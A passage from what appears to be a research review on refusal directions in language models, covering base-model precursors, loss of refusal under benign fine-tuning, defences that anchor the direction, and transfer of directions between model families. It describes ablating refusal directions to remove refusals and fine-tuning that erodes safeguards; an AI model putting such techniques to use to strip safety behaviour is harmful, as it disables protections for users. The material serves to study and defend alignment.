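*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* supports the same conclusion with a larger model, OLMo 3 7B. The base model's harmful-minus-harmless direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the aligned model's refusal direction. Unrelated directions with the same uneven variance would stay below 0.070 in 95% of cases, so the base model had a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Estimation noise does not explain the low cosine, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.99 with each other in both models. Over 13 checkpoints from the last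 stage of pretraining, the base direction settled into its final position without moving closer to the aligned model's refusal direction, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

The study also found that a three-dimensional subspace for moral content had almost reached its final position by the end of pretraining. Here too, SFT made the large change. It turned the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with its earlier position, and the subspace stayed there through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. These results show that post-training did not simply scramble the model's coordinates.

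Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) report contrary evidence in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*. They gave harmful and harmless requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, using labels to mark the user and assistant turns. The base models refused an average of 48% of the harmful requests and only 3% of the harmless ones. The chat models refused 90% of the harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model's activations increased refusals, and ablating it greatly reduced them. They concluded that chat training strengthens a mechanism that these base models already have.

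Base models may have learned to refuse from other chatbots. Web text collected after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 contains many chatbot refusals, and readers of the post pointed out that Qwen 2's developers had included instruction data in its pretraining. The same may be true of Qwen 1.5. LLaMA 1 is a useful check because its web data are older. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but usually in short, blunt statements, and ablating a refusal direction did not stop these refusals. One author of the post later commented that Pythia 12B, another model with older training data, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, although many of its replies claimed incompetence or misunderstanding.

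Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% also qualifies the contrast that Du and colleagues draw between truthfulness and refusal. In their truthfulness tests, every steering prompt included four worked examples with "TRUE" or "FALSE" as the answer. The refusal tests included no examples of refusals. Part of the difference may be that the prompts showed the base model how to express a judgement of truth but did not instruct it to act as an assistant that declines requests.

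### Created, amplified or connected

Two separate tests on the base model make these disagreements easier to sort out. Let $\hat r$ be the aligned model's refusal direction. The first test is whether the base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts already differ along $\hat r$. The second is whether adding $\hat r$ to the base model's activations makes it refuse more often than adding a random direction of the same length.

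| | Adding $\hat r$ makes the base model refuse | Adding $\hat r$ has no such effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful and harmless prompts differ along $\hat r$** | Amplified: training strengthens a working mechanism | Connected to output: training gives an existing distinction an effect on refusal |
| **They do not differ along $\hat r$** | Connected to input: training lets harmfulness trigger an existing way of refusing | Created: training builds both |

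Kissane and colleagues' results for Qwen and Gemma point to amplification. Adding the chat direction to the base models caused refusals, and ablating it removed refusals they were already producing, so the base models must have used this direction. The evidence for LLaMA 1 is less clear, because adding the direction caused refusals but ablating it did not remove them.

The OLMo results are compatible with two or three of the cells. Labunets used ablation in a base model that hardly refused anything, and ablation can only remove refusals. The cosine of 0.155 in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* means only 2.4% of the squared length of the base model's difference lies along the aligned direction. This may still be enough to separate the prompts if the activations vary little along that direction. Neither study reports adding the aligned direction to the base model, so neither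 rules out that doing so would make it refuse.

The token at which a direction is measured also matters. In the aligned OLMo 3 model, the refusal direction comes from a control token in the chat template, where the reply begins. Such a token has a clear function after chat training but may have none before it. For example, when Kissane and colleagues used the exact chat template with Gemma's base model, it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so they had to change the template's labels. A base model could therefore have a relevant direction at the words of the request but no comparable one at the control token. OLMo 3 is also unusual because it seldom refuses. In the ablation test, its refusal rate started at only 25% and fell to zero.

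The difference between detecting harm and acting on it also explains how a chat direction can work in a base model when the base direction fails in the chat model. A cosine is symmetric, but the effect of steering depends on what the target model responds to. Suppose both models refuse when their activations move far enough along the chat direction $\hat r$, and the base direction, which is the base model's mean difference, has a cosine of 0.155 with $\hat r$. Adding $\hat r$ then works in both models. Adding the base direction moves the activations only 15.5% as far along $\hat r$, and ablating it removes 2.4% of an activation that lies along $\hat r$. Du and colleagues' finding about forward transfer and Kissane and colleagues' finding about backward transfer can therefore both be true of the same models.

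Other studies suggest that post-training often connects parts the model already has. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal, showing that a model can recognise harm without refusing, which this account requires. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a similar separation for political censorship. A Yi model's activations distinguished politically sensitive prompts from others, but the model did not censor its answers. The paper concludes that post-training mainly determines what a model does with distinctions it already makes, but notes that other internal arrangements could produce the same observations.

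*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) offers more direct evidence from small models trained on copying tasks and then trained to refuse one of them. Refusal depended on the same components that had mattered most for copying, and the mix of pretraining tasks determined which components those were. This shows that fine-tuning can reuse existing circuits, but copying is far simpler than judging whether a request is harmful, so we can't infer from this result how much reuse occurs in a large chat model.

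The evidence so far suggests that alignment training amplified a refusal direction already present in the base models of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. For OLMo, the evidence shows that SFT set the refusal direction used in the final model, but not whether the base model could already use that direction to refuse.

### Varied refusals and weaker single directions

If SFT sets the direction, the wording of the refusals may matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Labunets works out why for the first token of a reply. Let *h* be the last layer's activation just before the reply, *p* the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, and *W* the matrix whose columns are the output vectors of the tokens. If the training answer starts with token *t*, the gradient of the loss is

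$$\nabla_h = Wp - w_t .$$

A training step goes against the gradient, so it pushes *h* toward $w_t$ and away from the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with the same word, every harmful example pushes *h* toward the same vector, and the changes concentrate in one direction.

This may also explain Ra-SFT's different geometry. If answers to harmful and harmless requests open with the same reasoning marker, the pull toward $w_t$ is identical for both and cancels in the difference of means. Predicting the first token then doesn't require the model to separate the two kinds of request at the end of the prompt.

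Labunets measures concentration with the *stable rank* of a matrix, $\|M\|_F^2/\sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_1$ is its largest singular value. It is 1 if all the rows are parallel, and *k* if *k* orthogonal directions are equally strong. For a table that records each refusal's first token, the stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if eighty refusals all begin with "I", and 16 if they are divided equally among 16 first tokens.

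In the finished OLMo 2 model, simulated training steps on refusals changed the activations in ways that resembled the refusal geometry. The changes had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts, as did the differences between harmful activations and the harmless mean. In a middle layer, the main axis of the changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Labunets takes this as evidence that gradients from such steps shaped the refusal direction during training.

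The evidence is indirect, because these gradients pass through a model that already has a refusal direction. Training steps toward random English words moved the activations along roughly the same axis, but in the opposite direction. When a model is about to refuse, training it toward any other output tends to move the activations back along its refusal axis. Taking the same measurement in the base model, before it is trained on any refusal examples, would better test how the direction arose.

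Labunets also changed the training data directly, teaching the OLMo 2 Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions using sets of refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. He compared the resulting models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. As the openings became more varied, the stable rank of the refusal activations rose, and ablating the mean-difference direction removed fewer refusals.

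A higher stable rank does not by itself show that the model has several independent refusal directions. Labunets removed only one direction at a time and did not test whether each direction controls refusal separately, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Some of the effect may also come from the estimate, because choosing prompts whose refusals had more varied openings raised the stable rank and made ablation slightly less effective even without further training. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

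When comparing training methods, the opening words of the refusals need to match. Otherwise, SFT on one dataset and preference optimisation on another could produce different geometry because one set of refusals nearly always starts with "I'm sorry" and the other does not.

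## Further fine-tuning of an aligned model

Companies often fine-tune an aligned chat model on their own data for a particular job. The model may then refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the new data are harmless. For example, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank, but complied after 200 training steps on everyday requests from Alpaca. It still refused when trained for the same amount on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, instead.

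The refusal direction may have moved during this training, which may explain the weaker refusals. Fine-tuning starts from the aligned model's weights, so we can compare the directions before and after it without a rotation.

### Three explanations for weaker refusal

Let $r_0$ be the aligned model's refusal direction before scaling to unit length, and $r_t$ the same vector re-estimated after further training. Further training could rotate the direction, so that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts along a different line. It could also move the activations for harmful prompts closer to those for harmless ones. Or it could make the later layers stop acting on the direction, so that the model answers harmful prompts even though their activations there are unchanged.

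To tell these apart, we need the gap between the harmful and harmless means along the original direction as well as the gap along the new one. If θ is the angle between $r_0$ and $r_t$, the two gaps are related by

$$r_t\cdot\hat r_0 = \|r_t\|\cos\theta .$$

| Explanation | Gap along the original direction | Gap along the new direction | Adding the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction rotates | Shrinks | Stays the same | Restores refusal if later layers still respond to it |
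| Activations stop reaching it | Shrinks | Shrinks | Restores refusal |
| Later layers stop acting on it | Stays the same | Stays the same | Has little effect |

Merely rotating the refusal direction may not weaken refusal, because the later layers may adapt to the new direction. But if those layers still respond only to the old direction, rotation affects them as if the activations had stopped reaching it. A low cosine between the old and new directions is therefore weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

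### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked this cosine during training in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. (They are a different group from the one behind *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*.) They used LoRA to train the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. At several checkpoints, they re-estimated the refusal direction at every layer and compared it with the original.

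The direction drifted throughout training in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. In the Llama models the drift tended to be larger in deeper layers, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers. Across six sets of harmful prompts, the share of replies without a standard refusal phrase also rose, from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2.

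Du and colleagues guess that drift weakens refusal, and they test this by constraining the drift. The timing is weak evidence for the guess, because they attribute the early drift to large updates caused by high initial training loss, and such updates would change much else in the model.

### Three tasks in different orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separately tracked the direction's angle, its length and the model's dependence on it. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, again with LoRA, to complete code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one task after another in all six possible orders.

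Every training order raised harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. On 240 test requests, it rose from 52% to an average of 69% in Mistral, and from 6% to 34% in Llama. The order mattered a great deal. Llama's rate right after training on science questions was only 10% when they came first, but averaged 48% when they came last.

In three of the orders, they also mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 examples: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers. *Replay* trains the model on these refusals and answers. *Distillation* trains it to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same examples. The table gives averages over the three orders after the last task. The direction's length is relative to the original, and the gap is the product of the cosine and the length.

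| Model and training | Cosine with original | Length | Gap along original direction | Harmful compliance | Refusals removed by ablating current direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 69.6% | −29% |
| Mistral, replay | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 46.7% | 32% |
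| Mistral, both | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Llama, original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, replay | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 4.9% | 71% |
| Llama, both | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.4% | 54% |

Training on the tasks alone rotated the direction by about 43 degrees in Mistral and 27 degrees in Llama. Replay rotated it slightly further in both models but nearly eliminated harmful compliance. In Llama, replay also left a slightly smaller gap along the original direction than training on the tasks alone. Therefore, neither a rotated direction nor a smaller gap is enough to make a model answer harmful requests.

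If training moves harmful and harmless prompts toward refusal by the same amount, the difference between their means doesn't change, which may explain part of this result. Replay did make the models refuse more harmless prompts. On XSTest, which also supplied the harmless prompts for estimating the direction, Mistral's refusals rose from 5% to 28%. Harmful prompts could therefore lie further along the original direction than before, even though the gap between the two sets had shrunk. Reporting the average position of each set as well as their difference would show whether this happened.

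Distillation kept the direction almost unchanged, but it also kept most of the original model's behaviour, so Mistral still answered 47% of harmful requests.

The ablation results show that the surviving refusals can have different causes. After Llama trained on the tasks alone, ablating its current direction removed 65% of its remaining refusals, about the same share as before training. After replay, it removed only 6%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that another direction or another layer could be responsible, so the 6% result doesn't show that refusal has become multidimensional. The negative figure for Mistral matters little, because that model refused only about 15% of the 60 test prompts and the change is only two or three prompts.

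Variation over random seeds is too small to explain the differences between methods. Across three seeds for one of the task orders, harmful compliance after training on the tasks alone had a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points in Mistral and 2.5 in Llama. In Llama, ablation removed 6% of refusals after replay (standard deviation 1 point) and 69% after distillation (2 points). For Mistral trained on the tasks alone, however, the share of refusals removed by ablation had a standard deviation of 36 points.

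### Harmfulness remains decodable

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They used eight chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Gemma and OLMo families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on five datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), Code-Alpaca (programming), GSM8K (math) and MedQA (medical questions). They used three seeds for each combination of model and dataset, for a total of 120 runs. They also trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on the three instruction datasets, for another 18 runs.

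In 84 of the 138 runs, harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, the threshold for counting refusal as weakened. The instruction datasets caused nearly all of these cases. GSM8K weakened refusal only in OLMo 2 13B, and MedQA did not weaken it in any model.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. On the same three datasets, Llama 3.1 8B answered 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Qwen3 8B answered 23% to 34% after LoRA and 41% to 71% after full fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low rank, because the LoRA runs also changed only the attention weights and used a learning rate ten times higher.

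The LoRA runs that differed only in seed had a median spread of 5 percentage points in harmful compliance and a maximum of 26. Qwen3 14B, for example, answered 10%, 13% or 36% of harmful requests after training on Code-Alpaca, depending on the seed. Full fine-tuning of Llama on Dolly had an even wider spread, from 54% to 84%. A single run per dataset is therefore weak evidence that one dataset is safer than another.

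To look inside the models, the researchers trained linear probes on each aligned model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. Following Zhao and colleagues, they read the activations at the last token of the request, where harmfulness is clearest, and at the last token of the chat template, where refusal is. They measured separation as

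$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful requests} - \text{mean score on harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation of the scores}} .$$

The table gives the median separation as a fraction of the aligned model's.

| Measurement | Request token, refusal weakened | Request token, refusal kept | Template token, refusal weakened | Template token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
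| Probe refitted after fine-tuning | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Original mean-difference direction | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Original probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The original probe worked as well as before at the request's last token in every model, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. But at the template's last token, harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed in place.

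Rotation accounts for a little under half of the lost separation at this token. A refitted probe can follow the information to a new direction, and refitting raises the separation from 0.38 to 0.67. The rest of the loss is a real reduction in how well a linear probe can separate the activations for the two kinds of request.

The results for individual requests also suggest that activations no longer extend as far along the direction after fine-tuning. On a scale where the aligned model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the median position at the template token was 0.39 for harmful requests that the fine-tuned models answered and 0.62 for those they still refused. At the request token, the answered ones were still at 0.95. The aligned model's scores did little to predict which requests its fine-tuned versions would answer, so most of the answered requests were probably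 not borderline cases before fine-tuning.

Training normally moves directions somewhat at the template token, because the model computes the first token of its answer there and every example trains it on new answers. The probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, lost 28% of its separation in models that kept refusing. A change of that size in a refusal direction would therefore be weak evidence of damage to safety.

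A more serious objection is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the probe at the request token may only detect how the requests end. Earlier experiments showed that this can happen with a probe at the last token, and such a probe would keep working after any fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found that their probes were weaker on requests from other sources, even in the aligned models. On those requests, separation in the models with weakened refusal was 0.84 at the request token and 0.46 at the template token, which is a smaller difference but still a large one. On XSTest's matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, separation at the request token was 0.96. Dataset style therefore explains part of the near-perfect result, but probably not the contrast between the two tokens.

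Across all 138 runs, harmful compliance tended to rise more in runs with lower separation at the template token (rank correlation −0.87). But the relationship varied between models. In five of the Gemma fine-tunes, separation fell to between 0.42 and 0.50 and harmful compliance rose by at most 8 points, while in Qwen3 32B separation stayed at 0.57 or above and harmful compliance rose by 11 to 20 points.

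The timing of the rise in harmful compliance is harder to explain by separation alone. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median separation had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 steps and was 0.45 after 200. Harmful compliance rose by 9 points in the first 25 steps and by 22 in total, so more than half of the rise came after step 25, while separation barely changed. Perhaps many requests were near the threshold for refusal by then and a small further movement was enough for the model to comply, or perhaps the later layers were also changing. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token.

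### Do later layers stop acting on the signal?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the damage from harmless fine-tuning mainly to the final layer's computation. The study identified this cause by exchanging activations between the models before and after fine-tuning. It also applied the model's final output step at each layer to see which kinds of words the activations favoured. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and went higher.

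These results may be compatible with Cao and colleagues' seemingly conflicting finding that the models with weakened refusal diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. The refusal direction separates prompts that the model refuses from prompts that it answers, so a stronger push toward compliance can move an activation back along that direction even if the push toward refusal survives. And unless an exchange at the final layer covers only what that layer adds, it also carries over changes from earlier layers. Restoring refusal that way would not show that the damage began at the final layer, because the final activations determine the answer in any model.

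Stability also depends on the direction. The harmfulness direction at the request token survives fine-tuning, but later computation turns it into refusal less reliably. At the template token, activations no longer have a large component along the refusal direction. For harmless fine-tuning, this explanation fits the evidence better than rotation alone or a failure confined to the final layer.

### Holding the direction or cone in place

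If drift causes the loss of refusal, preventing it should preserve refusal. Du and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|\hat r^{(l)}\cdot x_j^{(l)} - \hat r^{(l)}\cdot x_{j,0}^{(l)}\right| .$$

Here $\hat r^{(l)}$ is the original refusal direction at layer *l*, $x_j^{(l)}$ is the current activation at answer token *j*, and $x_{j,0}^{(l)}$ is its value before training. The penalty keeps each training example at its original position along that direction. The table gives the average share of replies without a refusal phrase.

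| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% | 19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61% | 71% | 69% |
| Light penalty, last layer only | 48% | 70% | 46% |
| Light penalty, all layers | 29% | 63% | 36% |
| Strong penalty at first, then none | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Strong penalty at first, with 1,000 safety examples | 13% | 9% | 18% |
| SWAT | 28% | 31% | 56% |

The penalty reduced the drift, and scores on the reasoning task stayed within about one percentage point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. Applying it to all layers worked better than applying it only to the last layer, which is further evidence that the failure is not confined to the end of the network. A strong penalty throughout training protected refusal better than a light one but reduced the gains on the task. Using the strong penalty only at the start avoided most of that reduction, so the early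 changes seem to matter most.

These results show that the penalty limits the loss of refusal, but not that it works by preventing rotation. The penalty holds the activations' positions along the original direction, so it also keeps them from moving less far along it. The experiments also don't test a penalty on a random direction or an equally prominent unrelated one, which could preserve refusal simply by making the model change less. SWAT, an earlier method, gives some reason to consider this possibility. Without using the refusal direction, it shifts early learning onto parts of the network whose changes do little harm to safety. It did better than the direction penalty in Llama 3, but worse in the other two models.

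In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) protected a refusal cone of the kind Wollschläger and colleagues described. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained small edits to its activations, penalizing the part of each edit that lay in the span of the original cone. They measured how much of an activation lay in this span. Separately, they re-estimated the cone to see whether it had moved, and calculated *cone drift* as 1 minus the average cosine of the principal angles between the old and new spans.

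Without the penalty, training Llama 3.1 8B shortened the harmful activations' projection onto the original span to 68% of its starting length. Cone drift reached 0.31, and harmful compliance rose from 7% to 41%. Stronger penalties steadily reduced the damage. At the strongest setting, the projection stayed at 96%, cone drift was 0.05 and harmful compliance was 7%, the same as before training, while the score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.749. This steady improvement is good evidence that the penalty itself protects refusal. But the projection and the cone changed together at every setting, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

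The protected span may also contain much more than refusal. Before training, the cosine between harmful activations and their projections onto the span was 0.91, so about 83% of the activations' squared length lay in four dimensions. A penalty on these directions could therefore preserve many properties at once. An equally restrictive penalty on four other prominent directions would be a useful control.

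RefusalGuard also reduced harmful compliance after training on harmless data. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B answered 36% of harmful requests from one benchmark with LoRA and 3.5% with RefusalGuard. The LoRA figure is much higher than the 0.3% that Cao and colleagues measured in all three of their LoRA runs with the same model and dataset. The two studies may differ in how long they trained the model or how they judged its answers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

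Constraints can also improve safety by changing a model's representations instead of preserving them. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied guard models, which screen other models' inputs and outputs. Adding a penalty during harmless fine-tuning increased the distance between the harmful and benign classes from 37.1 in the original model to 62.7, so the improvement can't come only from preserving the original geometry.

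Protecting the place where damage first appears doesn't always work either. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studies training on a few harmful examples and identifies the region where restoring the original activations brings back refusal. It then freezes that region and repeats the training, but the damage can arise elsewhere.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay results show that drift can occur without a loss of refusal, but they don't rule out drift as a cause of that loss in ordinary fine-tuning. Replay trains the model further to refuse, which may compensate for the damage through a different mechanism. That would fit the finding that Llama's refusals after replay hardly depended on its current direction.

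A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model without constraints and then restore only its original projections, prompt by prompt, much as Chang and colleagues transferred projections between training runs. If refusals returned, that would show the later layers still respond to the original direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) comes close to this test. It built the original refusal direction into one layer of a Llama 2 7B chat model that had been fine-tuned on medical data. This lowered the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 4%, so the later layers evidently still responded to that direction. But even before the repair, the model had answered none of the plainly worded harmful requests, so the result provides little evidence about models that have lost their ordinary refusals.

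## Different model families: carrying a refusal direction across by a linear map

Models from different families often have activations of different widths. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers per token, Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 and Qwen2.5 1.5B has 1,536, so the cosine between their refusal directions is undefined. Equal widths don't make the cosine much more informative. Bosco and Srinivasan compared refusal directions from models of width 4,096 without a map and found a cosine of about 0.01, which is within the range expected by chance. Even two pretraining runs of the same recipe end up in rotated coordinates, so a cosine near zero between families doesn't show whether the models refuse in similar ways. Kim and Han (2026) point out in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* that the families also differ in their tokenisers and training procedures.

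Researchers therefore fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, apply it to the refusal direction, and test whether the result works in the second model. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), an early example, moved steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors between models of up to 3 billion parameters, according to Armstrong and colleagues. It used autoencoders and affine maps (a linear map plus a constant), each trained on data from the task in question, and this choice of data matters a great deal.

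### Eleven models and 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues ran the largest test, with eleven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Pairing each model as source with every other model as target gives 110 ordered pairs. They computed the refusal direction in the usual way, as the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They measured it halfway through the network in every target except Qwen2.5 72B, whose own direction worked only at three quarters of the depth.

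They fitted the map by ridge regression. If the rows of *X* and *Y* hold the source's and the target's centred activations on the fitting prompts, the map is

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y .$$

They chose λ by leaving out one prompt at a time and predicting it from the rest. They used no labels to fit the map, and they fitted it on different prompts from the ones they used to define the direction.

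They added the carried direction to the target's activations and counted refusals on 64 further harmless prompts. From five strengths, they chose the lowest at which the target's own direction made it refuse at least half of the prompts. Recovery is the rise in refusals from the carried direction divided by the rise from the target's own. For example, at one fixed strength, averaged over targets, the target's own direction raised refusals from 2% to 66% and a carried one raised them from 2% to 45%. That is a rise of 43 percentage points against 64, or a recovery of 67%.

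Mistral 7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, so it served only as a source. This leaves 100 pairs for refusal, each run five times on different samples of prompts. The table also includes the coverage score, explained below.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Coverage score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 600 school mathematics problems | 0.46 | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 0.88 | 54% |
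| The same, plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts from other datasets | 0.96 | 88% |
| The same 5,400, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 0.97 | 102% |
| The same 5,400, plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts | 0.995 | 102% |
| *Control:* random source direction, ordinary-question map | – | 0% |
| *Control:* random direction in the target | – | 1% |

The 54% has a wide interval, from 37% to 70%, because the pairs share models. Recovery also varied widely between targets, averaging 12% in Qwen2.5 7B and 81% in Gemma 2 2B. When the fit included harmful and harmless prompts, every target reached at least 97%. Over the full range of strengths, carried directions had 95% of the native effect, so a recovery above 100% doesn't mean that a carried direction beats the native one in general.

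Refusal directions transferred almost as well between families as within them. Under the ordinary-question map, recovery was 58% within families and 53% across them, a difference well inside the uncertainty. With the extra prompts, it was 102% in both cases. Model size also made little difference. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B had 101% of the native effect in Llama 3.1 70B, and a direction transferred the other way had 96%.

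The ablation results were less clear. Recovery was 71% with the ordinary-question map and 82% with the full set of extra prompts, but the intervals overlap almost entirely.

### The coverage score

Why should 32 extra prompts make such a difference to a map fitted on 5,400? Write $\delta_S$ for the source's refusal direction before scaling, as a row vector, so that the carried direction is $\delta_S W$. Now suppose that the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, $Y = XA$ plus noise. The target's own direction is then $\delta_S A$ on average, while the carried one is

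$$\delta_S W = \delta_S S A, \qquad S = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X .$$

The two differ only through *S*. Along each principal axis of the fitting prompts, *S* multiplies the direction's component by $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$, where $s_i$ measures how much the prompts vary along that axis. Components along which the prompts vary a lot survive nearly intact, and components along which they never vary disappear. The *coverage score* is the share of the direction's length that is left,

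$$c = \frac{\|\delta_S S\|}{\|\delta_S\|} .$$

Suppose the refusal direction has equal components along two axes, (1, 1), and the fitting prompts vary a lot along the first ($s_1 = 9\lambda$) and little along the second ($s_2 = \lambda/9$). *S* turns the direction into (0.9, 0.1). The coverage score is 0.64, and the direction has rotated by 39 degrees, so it now lies almost entirely along the first axis. If new prompts raise $s_2$ to $9\lambda$ as well, the result is (0.9, 0.9), which has exactly the same direction as the original. A few prompts can do this if they vary strongly along an axis on which thousands of others barely vary.

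Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle θ between the expected carried and native directions satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|A\|\,\|\delta_S\|}{\|\delta_S A\|} \ge 1 ,$$

where κ is large if the true map *A* shrinks the refusal direction much more than it shrinks other directions. In the best case, κ = 1, the angle is at most 28 degrees for the ordinary-question map and 6 degrees for the map with all the extra prompts. If κ is above about 2.1, the bound for the ordinary-question map allows any angle at all.

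The score *c* can be computed without labels from the target, and it predicted recovery fairly well. Across 3,500 runs, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.67. The relationship looked something like a threshold, with runs scoring at least 0.95 recovering 99% on average and runs scoring below 0.8 recovering 4%. But *c* doesn't predict which pairs of models will transfer well through a given map. For the ordinary-question map, its correlation with recovery across pairs was −0.05, which is unsurprising because κ differs between pairs and *c* doesn't include it.

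The subject of the fitting prompts matters less than what the activations contain. Another direction in the study picks out correct answers to science questions. The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of that direction's effect, although 600 of the 5,400 fitting prompts came from the same science test. The fitting prompts contained only the questions, while the direction is defined on questions followed by a candidate answer.

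Coverage also explains an older negative result. Armstrong (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, reported that maps fitted on one domain fail on another, with a mean *R*² of −3.83. (A negative *R*² means the map's predictions are worse than always guessing the average activation.) In the newer study, maps fitted on one domain had an *R*² of 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the others, while a single map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47. The models' activations correspond, but a map can't extrapolate to prompts unlike those it was fitted on.

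### Carried or rebuilt?

The map that gives 102% was fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, and the difference between the two defines a refusal direction. So the map may be supplying the target's own direction instead of translating the source's. Using separate prompts for the map and the direction rules out the most extreme version of this problem, in which a source made of random numbers transfers perfectly, but leaves a milder version.

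To see it, imagine fitting the map on mismatched pairs, but shuffling only within each group. Every harmful prompt in the source is paired with a different harmful prompt in the target, and the same goes for the harmless ones. All that the two models' activations now have in common is which group a prompt belongs to. With *n* prompts, half of them harmful, $X^\top Y$ is on average $\tfrac{n}{4}\,\delta_S^\top\delta_T$, where $\delta_T$ is the target's own direction, and so

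$$\delta_S W = \tfrac{n}{4}\left[\delta_S (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta_S^\top\right]\delta_T .$$

The bracket is a positive number, so apart from sampling noise, the carried direction is the target's own direction, and recovery would be close to 100%. The source contributes only some difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which could be just a difference in punctuation.

Two details of the results suggest that something like this happens. First, Mistral 7B refused at most 20% of harmless prompts when its own refusal direction was added, at any strength. Yet when the fit included all the extra prompts, all 500 runs recovered at least 67%, including the 50 that carried Mistral's direction. A direction can apparently produce refusals in other models without producing many in the model it came from.

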